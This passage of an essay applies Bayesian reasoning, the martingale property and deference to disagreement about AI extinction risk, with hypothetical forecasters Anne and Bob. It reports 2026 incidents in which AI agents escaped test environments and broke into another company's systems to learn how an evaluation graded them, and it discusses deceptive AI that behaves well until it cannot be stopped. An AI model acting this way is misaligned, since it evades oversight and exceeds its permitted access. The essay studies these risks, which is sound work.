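The last column is for a new claim from the source on an unrelated question. Anne, at 80%, will find it quite persuasive, and Bob will almost ignore it. They began by judging the source in the same way, but after a single statement they have different likelihood ratios for everything it says from now on. If Anne's friends keep sending Bob alarming claims, each one he finds implausible will make him less willing to believe the next.

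Distrust of this kind can only weaken evidence. If Bob thought a source was worthless, its assertion would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and his credence would not change. Hearing someone assert H would lower his credence in H only if he thought that person was more likely to assert it if it was false. It also takes much more distrust to resist many sources than to resist one. If three independent sources each had an even chance of being reliable and all asserted H, Bob's credence would rise from 5% to about 59%. So Anne can expect distrust to keep him doubtful only if he has little trust in nearly all the people who warn him, or thinks they are all repeating a single source.

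Many critics of AI warnings do think this. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes three versions of the charge that the warnings serve AI companies. In one, the companies are advertising how powerful their products are. In another, they are distracting people from harms that AI already causes. In the most popular version, they want rules that only large companies could meet. Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies. Most researchers in the 2024 survey he cites were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. In terms of the model, he is arguing that the warnings come from many independent sources.

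People who worry about AI can be just as suspicious of their critics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes Twitter accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying those attacks for reasons of their own, but accepts that well-funded groups also spread the message about AI risk. Each side can therefore point to the other's funding, and a person who discounts every source with an interest in the outcome would have few sources left to learn from.

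### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, worked out that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his investors were asking for more money than he had. The SEC's Inspector General investigated why the agency had missed the fraud and published a report in August 2009.

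Markopolos gave the SEC his reasons, so private information doesn't explain the agency's doubts. His 2005 submission listed about 30 warning signs, many of which anyone could check. For example, Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more stock-index options than existed on the exchange.

According to the Inspector General's report, enforcement staff discounted Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor, and some suspected that he wanted a reward. They also thought they had already dealt with most of what he alleged, because SEC examiners had recently looked into Madoff's business for another kind of misconduct and found no fraud. Markopolos took no reassurance from an examination that hadn't verified Madoff's trades. Some of the staff were also too inexperienced to understand how Madoff claimed to make his money.

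But distrust and a different reading explain only why the staff weren't convinced, not why nobody checked. The Inspector General found that a simple inquiry to an outside party could have revealed that Madoff wasn't making the trades he claimed. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that would have held his securities, but they didn't follow it up. In the distrust model, Bob still gives H a 14% chance after hearing from a source he half trusts, which is easily enough to justify such an inquiry when H is an enormous fraud.

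Several mechanisms were therefore at work in this case, and the most important may be that the officials did not check. The case gives Anne some support, because it shows that a detailed and correct warning can fail to persuade the responsible officials for eight years. But if an easy check would settle her question, she has to predict that Bob will not make it, even though a rational person who was merely distrustful would.

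### The AI agent incidents of 2026

No such check exists for most forecasts about AI, so more depends on how people interpret events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the restricted environments where companies were testing them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September and objected to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person. In the best-known case, agents broke into another company's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

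In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe two opposite reactions to these incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure to give the agents the right goals, and they expect this problem to get harder to fix as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Most cybersecurity specialists saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) goes further and argues that the real danger is mundane, and that the companies make it worse by being preoccupied with a future machine god.

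These readings imply different likelihood ratios. If the incidents came from a problem that grows with the agents' abilities, they are more probable under H. If they came from carelessness that ordinary security practice would correct, they would happen about as often whether or not AI was going to kill everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly share Bob's interpretation. They treat the incidents mainly as a matter of security, and they think the incidents support their view of AI progress because people noticed the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. But they also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they call for urgent work on controlling agents. The same events can raise someone's estimate of one danger without raising their estimate of the risk of extinction.

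Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, separates the dangers in the same way. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the idea that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense." He does worry about cybersecurity and product liability, and he worries more about agents than about chatbots. For somebody with these views, an agent that breaks into a computer system is an example of a risk he already accepted, and it provides almost no evidence about the one he rejects.

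The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about the larger question that autumn. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker as saying that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander disagrees and thinks intelligence is more general. He points out that the AI models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and he expects each generation to be more capable than the last until AI surpasses people.

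If Pinker is right about intelligence, an agent that hacks well has shown that it can hack, and we should be slow to infer anything about its ability to take over the world. If Alexander is right, the same feat is a sign of abilities that will spread to everything else. Robbins (2026) notes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary on the exchange, that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and that they disagree only about the nature of the machine. Beliefs about the nature of the machine are background beliefs of the kind Jern and colleagues describe. They affect how people read the incidents, and the incidents do little to settle which belief is right.

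*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, gave earlier evidence that disagreements over AI risk come from beliefs like these. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 AI experts and experienced forecasters who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither group changed its forecast much after discussing the question at length.

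The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer together. They expected one of the best of these questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty, so the two groups either expected little strong evidence by 2030 or disagreed about what it would show. The study found little sign that they had misunderstood each other. The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Their disagreement seems to have been largely about how fast the world can change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how common this is, but it suggests that arguments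 about each new incident are often about these underlying differences.

### Bob can tell the same story

If Anne can coherently expect Bob to stay doubtful because they read the evidence differently, Bob can coherently expect Anne to stay worried for the same reason. Bob thinks that H is probably false. He expects more contained accidents, each of which he will take as evidence that the safeguards work, and he can predict that each will make Anne more alarmed. He could complain that no amount of good news will change her mind before the date she has named.

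The accidents can't easily show which of them is right. Before the year begins, Anne gives a contained accident a 40% chance and Bob gives it 38%. Since both expected it about equally, neither can say afterwards that the accident discredited the other's reading. Anne needs other evidence to defend hers. She could check, for instance, whether contained accidents were more common in other technologies that later had disasters than in those that turned out to be safe.

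She should also check that some result would lower her credence. In the table, a year without an accident would take Anne from 50% to 20%. But some people who worry about AI expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is too late to stop it. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote and Pinker (2026) criticises in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, describes a superintelligent AI that waits until people think they have solved the problem of controlling it, makes the world rich and peaceful, and then kills everyone. Someone who believes this may be right to draw little comfort from a year without an accident. But she can't let both accidents and quiet years raise her credence unless some third result would lower it. If nothing would lower it, she is breaking the rule she expects Bob to follow.

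Dorst describes the temptation to say that other people's beliefs were predictable products of their circumstances and one's own were not, which he calls special pleading. Anne can avoid it by giving reasons for her likelihood ratio that don't depend on how confident she already is in H. She and Bob should be able to discuss how common contained accidents would be if H were true and if it were false, without first agreeing on whether H is true. If her only reason for treating the accidents as warnings is that she believes H, she has counted that belief twice, and the three accidents have given her no reason to move from 50% to 96%.

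## When decisive evidence comes too late

Bob may be willing to accept H given good enough evidence, and may agree with Anne about what that evidence would look like. She can still expect him to doubt H at the deadline if she thinks the evidence will be weak or hidden until then. In this case, Bob trusts what he hears, interprets it as Anne does, and would accept H if he had more time. The worried people Cowen met in Berkeley gave this kind of explanation when they told him that the end would come as a surprise.

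### How far Bob gets by the deadline

Suppose five signals arrive before the deadline, each right 60% of the time and independent of the others given the truth about H. If H is true, the most likely result is three signals for H and two against. The two against cancel two of those in favour, and the remaining signal multiplies Bob's odds by 1.5, raising his probability for H from 10% to about 14%. Even if all five favour H, his probability rises only to about 46%. Anne can therefore be certain that he will still think H more likely false than true, without thinking any less of his reasoning.

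With more time, signals of the same quality would persuade him.

| Signals before the deadline | Bob's most likely credence if H is true | Chance that he is still below 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 14% | 100% |
| 15 | 27% | 78% |
| 25 | 46% | 58% |
| 50 | 87% | 23% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 6% |

The deadline can fall well before the disaster, because a response takes time. If an AI system that nobody can stop would appear in 2032, and governments would need three years to negotiate and enforce a ban, the deadline is 2029. Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution that most of the bad scenarios include visible trouble first. He may be right, and Bob may be thoroughly alarmed by 2031, but by then Bob can't do anything useful. Anne doesn't need the much stronger claim that nobody will worry until AIs are in control.

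Weak evidence can't explain Anne's own confidence, though, since five such signals would hardly change her forecast either. The problem is worse when the danger is hidden. A dangerous AI system might behave well until nobody could stop it. If it would behave exactly as a safe system does, its good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change Anne's or Bob's forecast at all.

Perfect concealment is an extreme assumption, so let w be the chance that, if H is true, an unmistakable warning comes before the deadline. For simplicity, suppose the warning never comes if H is false and would convince Bob completely. Anne initially gives H a probability of 80%, and Bob gives it 10%.

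| Chance of a warning if H is true (w) | Anne's credence that H is true and Bob will still doubt it | Anne's credence at the deadline if no warning came | Bob's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | 60% | 75% | 8% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% | 5% |
| 90% | 8% | 29% | 1% |

Anne can think it more likely than not that H is true and Bob will miss it only if w is below about 38%. The table also shows that the more likely she thought a warning was, the more quiet years should reassure her, and that she can ignore them only if w is zero.

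The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is himself worried about AI, complains in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* that some worried people accept early evidence that they are right but stay just as confident when none appears. He thinks some dangers may show little sign in advance, but he still expects some clues and thinks people should look hard for them.

A forecaster can guard against this mistake by naming a date to reconsider the forecast. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people focused on AI doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine suspected that people kept feeling disaster was imminent without it getting any closer. The proposal is vague about what would count as "basically" the same, but people who accept it would have to treat some quiet years as evidence.

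### How Anne could know already

Cowen fairly asks, in his second question on Marginal Revolution, how anyone can be so well informed now about a sudden and furtive end. Whatever hides the danger from Bob also hides it from Anne. If nothing before the deadline distinguishes a world where H is true from one where it is false, then nothing so far has done so either, and her 80% can't come from anything she has observed. Cowen can accept that a hidden danger is possible and still ask what her confidence is based on.

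The usual defense of a forecast of AI disaster is that it rests on an argument about what AI much smarter than humans would be like, and that nobody needs to watch a disaster begin to see why it would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make such an argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concluding that such AI would wipe out humanity. In the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that they didn't intend the book's title to express complete certainty. They meant it as someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison.

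Another page of the supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, separates easy predictions from hard ones. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could see that nuclear weapons were possible and wrote a letter warning the United States about them, but he couldn't have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. Carlsmith similarly notes that everyone can predict their own death without knowing the date.

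These examples show that someone can foresee an outcome without seeing it approach, but they are less help in explaining why Bob disagrees. He already accepts that poison kills, because it has killed people before, and that he will die, because people always have. If the argument for H were as good as those, he could accept it today. He can consider an argument now, without waiting for it as he would for an accident or a test result. So if Anne's confidence comes from an argument, late evidence doesn't explain why it hasn't convinced Bob.

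Bob may never have heard the argument, in which case Anne should tell him. If he has heard it and thinks it is wrong, they disagree about the argument, and Anne has to show that she is the better judge of it. Timing matters only if Bob accepts part of the argument and is waiting for evidence about the rest.

Suppose H is true only if somebody builds AI far more capable than people, and that AI then kills everyone. Bob could arrive at 10% in different ways:

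| | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance that it kills everyone if so | Credence in H now | Credence in H once somebody has clearly built it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob doubts the technology | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Bob doubts the danger | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

Companies sell their AI systems and compete to show what they can do, so progress in the technology is usually visible. If Bob doubts that the technology will advance, he will therefore change his mind a great deal, and perhaps soon enough to matter. If he instead doubts the danger, he will hardly change his mind as the systems improve, because his question is how they will behave once nobody can control them, and he may not find out until it is too late. The timing explanation works best in this second case, but this is also where Bob is most likely to have considered Anne's argument about the danger and rejected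 it.

A real disagreement can include both a question that time will settle and one that it may not. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AIs will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Everyone will be able to see by 2029 whether this has happened. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and how much comfort to take from present ones mostly seeming nice. Several more years of nice behaviour may not settle that disagreement, since a deceptive system would also behave nicely.

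The physicist Enrico Fermi was once in Bob's position. In 1939, the year of Szilard's letter, he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first such reaction. Fermi changed his mind because he worked on the problem and saw the intermediate results, while most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Szilard didn't have to wait for the public, because Albert Einstein signed the letter and President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that autumn. The case supports Anne's claim that a person can be right about a technology years before there is decisive evidence. It also counts against her pessimism, because an argument from a trusted source reached people who could act on it almost six years before the first test.

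### The fire alarm argument

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applied this reasoning to AI, using Fermi's doubts as one of its examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Yudkowsky was answering people who said it was too early to work on making AGI safe and that everyone could start when it was closer. He argued that no event would ever make it clear to all of them that the time had come.

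The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. Of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of responding, somebody would have responded in 98% of groups.

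Yudkowsky's explanation is that people check whether others are worried and see them trying to look calm. People who see smoke seeping under a door have better grounds to believe in a fire than people who only hear an alarm. But the alarm lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

He gives several reasons to expect no such alarm for AGI. AI's first impressive achievements tend to come on tasks that turn out to be easier than people thought. Many once expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win at chess, but when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess doesn't require it. People can say the same of any later success, so the smoke is "always going to be arguable."

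Yudkowsky also doesn't trust experts to see AGI coming, because the date depends on what the leading project knows, and everyone else knows less. Even people in the lead can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. (The book's supplement has him saying a thousand years, so the exact figure is uncertain.) Researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers.

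He also cites a 2017 survey of 352 researchers. One version of a question produced a median date 121 years away for machines that could do every job, and a slightly different version produced 44 years. He concludes that the researchers had no real estimate. Readers who knew the survey pointed out in the comments that the group with the 121-year median had just answered questions about particular occupations, which may have led them to give later dates.

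He therefore predicted that people would remain about as uncertain as they were until very near the end. Signs might eventually become so blatant that it was acceptable to say AGI was ten years off, but he still expected disagreement in the last years or months.

The essay makes one argument about behaviour and another about belief. The students in the smoky room could all see the smoke, and Yudkowsky says the fear of looking foolish stopped them from acting. That explains why Bob might not act, or might not say what he thinks. To explain why Bob would not believe that AGI is near, Yudkowsky argues that every sign is ambiguous. Someone can also believe that AGI is near without thinking it dangerous.

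Yudkowsky predicted that many scientists would believe in AGI only when an AI seemed smart in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. But AI became good at conversation well before it could do everything else, so people had more warning than he expected. An undated forum post, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, says his essay was wrong in at least one key respect, because ChatGPT gave many people who had ignored AI a vivid sense of where it was going and made it much easier to ask for strong policies. The post adds that he was right in another way, since there was still no consensus that AGI might come soon.

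By November 2026, respectable people were saying that an AI takeover might be very close. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of one within three years. Someone who accepts the 2017 essay can take this as the late stage it described, when the signs are obvious because the end is close. A critic can take it as the alarm that the essay said would never come. The essay is compatible with either reading, so such warnings are a poor test of it.

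Yudkowsky later became even more pessimistic about other people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, in which he wrote that humanity isn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, "or even try very hard." According to the 2025 book's more restrained supplement, there is a strong chance that nobody will know when dangerous AI is coming until it is too late for the international community to do anything. This claim is about timing, and it applies to the authors as well as everyone else. They also wrote the book for the general public and gave away 1,000 copies on its first anniversary, which would be odd if they were sure that nobody could be persuaded in time.

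### Irving's version

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published in *TIME* in October, makes a more modest version of the timing argument. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The number is a rough estimate that reflects several unresolved, fundamental debates about AI, which he doesn't expect to be resolved until it is too late to change course. He concludes that AI development should be paused now.

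This largely avoids Cowen's charge that the worried treat themselves as oracles, because Irving says the answer will come too late for everyone, including him, not that he has seen it and others will miss it. Someone at 50% who expects little evidence before the deadline should expect to stay at about 50%, and can expect people at 10% to stay at about 10% for the same reason. But uncertainty about an argument doesn't by itself make its conclusion as likely as not, so the person at 50% still has to explain why an unresolved debate should leave them there, when the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study gave 0.12%.

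Irving's argument is mainly about what to do. If the evidence will come too late, waiting until we know amounts to deciding to do nothing, and Bob has to choose using the credence he has. Christiano made the same case in Toronto. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Christiano declined to give a number for the risk and told the audience it was plausible enough to prepare for, whether they thought it was 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry agrees that research into how AI systems work, at least, is worth doing whatever the odds, but thinks that how much to spend should depend on them. A pause would cost much more than research, so the difference between 5% and 90% matters more to Irving's proposal than to Henry's.

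### What the unworried should expect to believe later

The martingale property limits Bob as well as Anne, and Carlsmith uses it to challenge people who aren't worried. Suppose Bob gives even odds to being at 20% or higher at some later date. In the other half of cases his credence can't be less than zero, so on average he expects it to be at least 10%. By the martingale property, he must already be at 10% or more. In general:

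present credence ≥ chance of reaching a higher credence × that higher credence

So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold. For people with very low credences, this is a severe restriction. Carlsmith takes the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that credence can give at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If they think that the next generation of AI will probably be very impressive, and that seeing it would take them to 1%, then one in five million is far too low. (Thorstad also doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all.)

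Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that somebody would develop the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these imply that he would put the risk at about 8% if such AI arrived. But when he imagined facing a machine that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would make him. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate, a change that by his own rule he should have thought less than 50% likely. He suggests that he may simply have been wrong before.

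He blames a gap between what people believe in the abstract and what feels real to them. They predict that AI will improve, then are shocked when it does. In one of his examples, somebody is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart." They expect that their credence in doom would be 20% if they saw such a model and 10% if they saw a weaker one, so they say 18% now. But if seeing the scary model would actually raise their credence to 50%, they should say 42% now.

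The rule allows some predictable rises in probability. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so a mile before the place where it would be. You should expect to pass no sign, which would raise your chance of dying slightly, to 10%. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably harmless is in a similar position, and can expect to become a little more worried for a while. If the missing sign takes them to 50%, either they have learned something surprising or their earlier numbers were wrong.

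The rule also assumes that you trust your later judgment. A person with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise it today. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will know more, but he says this is a judgment call. He also applies the rule to people who are worried. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can put at most a 1% chance on their estimate ever falling to 99%. Anne, who is 80% sure, can put at most a 40% chance on hers ever falling to 50%.

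Carlsmith's argument suggests that Anne can try to influence Bob before the deadline by asking what he would believe if he saw certain things happen, and how likely he thinks they are. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI agents will run whole companies by 2030, and says that seeing this would put him at 40%, he should be at 20% or more today. Evidence that will come too late can therefore influence him early, but only if he thinks it is reasonably likely. If he expects to learn the truth only on the last day, he can stay at 10% until then, because he sees a 10% chance that he will be at 100% that day and a 90% chance that he will be at zero.

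### Whether people moved in 2025 and 2026

The forecast that others won't be persuaded covers the present as well as the future, so we can compare it with what people have said so far. No poll question matches H exactly, and the questions differ from poll to poll.

AI researchers may have become slightly more concerned. Henry describes the largest survey of them, which covered 2,778 people in 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics said the survey's framing was alarmist. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, over half gave at least a 10% chance. But wording alone changed the 2023 figure by 13 points, so the two surveys don't establish a trend. The 2024 survey was published in September 2026, but researchers answered it before that summer's agent incidents, so it doesn't measure their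 reaction to those incidents.

A larger share of the American public says it is worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of it. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll also found a large majority concerned. If people meant what they said, most Americans don't need persuading that the danger is serious, though they may not share Anne's 80%. But people risk nothing by telling a pollster that something is "somewhat likely", and many who said it might refuse to bet on it at even odds.

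Some forecasters admit they underestimated the public. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* compares the surprise over ChatGPT with the Covid pandemic. Its author had expected countries with and without lockdowns to differ more than they did, and had overlooked that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay at home without an order. A commenter calls this "sleepwalk bias", the habit of imagining that people will carry on as normal despite a danger they can see. This bias would make claim 4 seem more plausible than it is. Claim 4 may still be right, but Anne should check whether she imagines Bob in 2030 ignoring things that would alarm almost anybody.

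Politicians and officials have also begun to discuss the risk openly, as the Australian Treasury did in its May speech. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner says he used to think that governments could not be sane enough to intervene, but no longer does because some people in government will now listen to scientists. The speech and Sherman's gesture show that the subject has become respectable, but not how many officials think H is probable.

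### Changed beliefs and changed policies

Policy has moved less than opinion. In September 2026, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the AI industry and a struggle to turn warnings into action. *'I told you so' will be too late* (Irish Times, 2026) called slowing down right but practically and politically hard. Most of Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on other companies and on governments.

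Ordinary behaviour has also changed little. SmarterArticles points out that people read a warning about extinction and then ask a chatbot to summarise a document, perhaps within the hour. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Continuing to use chatbots is weak evidence that people's fear is insincere, because one person giving them up does nothing to reduce the risk.

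The record up to late 2026 is therefore more consistent with people believing the forecast but failing to act in time than with people not believing it. If Anne has been predicting disbelief, she should admit that the public has moved further than she expected, even if investors and many experts have not.

A change of belief could still matter later. Patel subtitled the episode with a line from the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Someone who thinks this may want to wait for clearer evidence, so that a pause has enough support to last. Irving would presumably reply that clear evidence may arrive after a pause has stopped being useful. They disagree about when that point comes, which the polls don't measure.

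### Evidence or trusted messengers

It is hard to separate the effects of events and messengers on public opinion in these years. The agent incidents of 2026 can't explain why 53% of people in one survey thought that AI would probably destroy humanity, because that survey came months earlier. The gap that opened between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls also suggests that events alone don't determine opinion.

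People who describe changing their minds often mention who was speaking. *Today might be my last birthday* credits a statement on extinction risk that hundreds of leading scientists signed, the well-known people who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize. Wells, a journalist, had been reading the same stories about AI as everyone else, but he writes that hearing from two of the world's top experts that week in Toronto made the risk feel "more real and urgent."

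Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had a similar effect on a larger scale. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. His statement was news more because of where he had worked than because of any new fact about AI. Even Marcus, who tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, valued Coxon's account as evidence of what people inside the companies think, but it did not change his view about extinction.

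Trusting a messenger can be rational. If Bob thinks that Christiano or Coxon knows more than he does, that person's alarm is evidence, as Anne's credence was when she had private test results. But if both have read only the same papers as Bob, the weight he gives their alarm should depend mainly on how well he thinks they judge arguments.

This matters to the timing explanation because messengers don't have to wait for decisive evidence. Hinton can speak before the deadline even if the danger stays hidden until after it. So when Anne predicts that Bob will still be doubtful, she has to show that the proof will come late and explain why nobody he trusts will persuade him first. But she can't treat each new convert as confirmation of H, because a respected scientist who was sincerely mistaken would have persuaded many of the same people.

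## What being alone tells the forecaster

Even if Anne is right that Bob will stay doubtful, she may be wrong to remain at 80%, because other people's opinions are evidence too. If she expects well-informed people to doubt H for as long as it matters, she has to decide how much their future doubt should change her confidence in H now.

### Deferring to a later consensus

Let C be the average credence in H that well-informed people will have at the deadline, when they will have seen several more years of evidence than Anne has now. Anne defers to them if she would adopt whatever credence they turn out to have. That is, for every possible value c:

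Anne's probability of H, given that C is c = c

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls someone you defer to completely an expert. His example is a weather forecaster. If you treat her as an expert and learn that she gives rain a 60% chance, you give it 60% too.

Suppose Anne thinks the consensus is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If she defers, she would be at 5% in the first case and 15% in the second, so her probability for H now must be the average, which is 10%. The same holds for any list of possible values:

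Anne's credence now = the consensus she expects

Deference links Cowen's question to the martingale property. If Anne defers to informed opinion, she can't expect it to end up far from her current credence. If her credence is 80% and she expects informed opinion to settle at 10%, she isn't deferring to it, and she needs a reason not to.

She might be unsure whether the consensus will deserve her trust. Suppose it will be 10%, and will deserve either complete deference or none.

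| Chance that the consensus deserves deference | Anne's credence if she would otherwise be at 80% | The highest credence she could have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 66% | 82% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 80% | 24% | 28% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The last column assumes that Anne would be certain of H if the consensus deserved no deference, which is the assumption most favourable to her. Even then, she can be 80% confident in H only if she thinks there is at most a 22% chance that the consensus deserves deference. She must therefore be at least 78% sure that the best-informed people at the deadline will not be a reliable guide to H. She needs evidence for this substantial claim about other people as well as for H.

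The date of the consensus matters. If H is that AI will kill everyone by 2050, anyone alive in 2060 will know H was false. So Anne can be sure that any consensus after 2050 will reject H, but she should learn nothing from this. The challenge is about what informed people will think at the deadline, while the question is still open.

Anne could have information that the others will lack. In Elga's example, you have seeded the clouds without the forecaster's knowledge, and she gives rain a 5% chance. If you trust her judgment, you should adopt the credence she would have if you told her about the seeding, not her 5%. Elga calls an advisor you treat this way a guru.

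In Anne's case, 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which is 36 times higher. If she trusts the judgment of informed people and disagrees only because she has extra information, that information must multiply their odds by 36. That would take more than four independent signals, each right 70% of the time, all favouring H, and none able to reach informed people before the deadline. A forecaster who argues from published research has no such private signals, so she has to claim that informed people will misjudge the evidence.

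### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the same rule for a person's own future opinions. Under his reflection principle, if you suppose that your credence in H will be x tomorrow, your credence in H on that supposition should be x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the martingale property. If you accept the principle, you already defer to your later self, because that person will have more evidence and will reason about as well as you do now. If the same is true of other informed people, you should trust them for the same reason.

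The exceptions to the principle show what could excuse Anne from following it. Elga describes one man who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive, and another who had sushi for breakfast and will have forgotten it in a year. Neither should now adopt the opinion he expects to have later. Anne could similarly claim that people's judgment about AI will be impaired, perhaps by the money they are making from it, or that they will have forgotten evidence that she remembers.

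A third exception is closer to Anne's situation. You are waiting for a train that has an even chance of coming, and if it comes, it will arrive in exactly an hour. You have no watch, so after 55 minutes you can't tell whether the hour is up, and your confidence that the train will come falls to 40%. You could foresee this fall from the start, but that was no reason to begin at 40%. If a disaster would happen at a level of AI ability that nobody can measure, people might also grow doubtful in the quiet years just before it. Anne could predict their doubt without sharing it. But your confidence in the train falls by only 10 points, and Anne has to explain a gap of 70.

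### Splitting the difference

To claim that informed people will misjudge the evidence, Anne needs a reason to prefer her judgment to theirs. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem with two people who have the same evidence. Suppose Bob is now as well informed as Anne. Elga says that Anne counts Bob as an epistemic peer if, setting aside her reasoning about H, she thinks they are equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree.

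Elga argues that she should then give his conclusion as much weight as her own. This is the equal weight view, the best-known form of conciliation. In the simplest version, Anne and Bob would average their forecasts of 80% and 10%, and both would move to 45%. Anne couldn't end up at 80% even if she had started at 100%, because averaging that with Bob's 10% gives only 55%.

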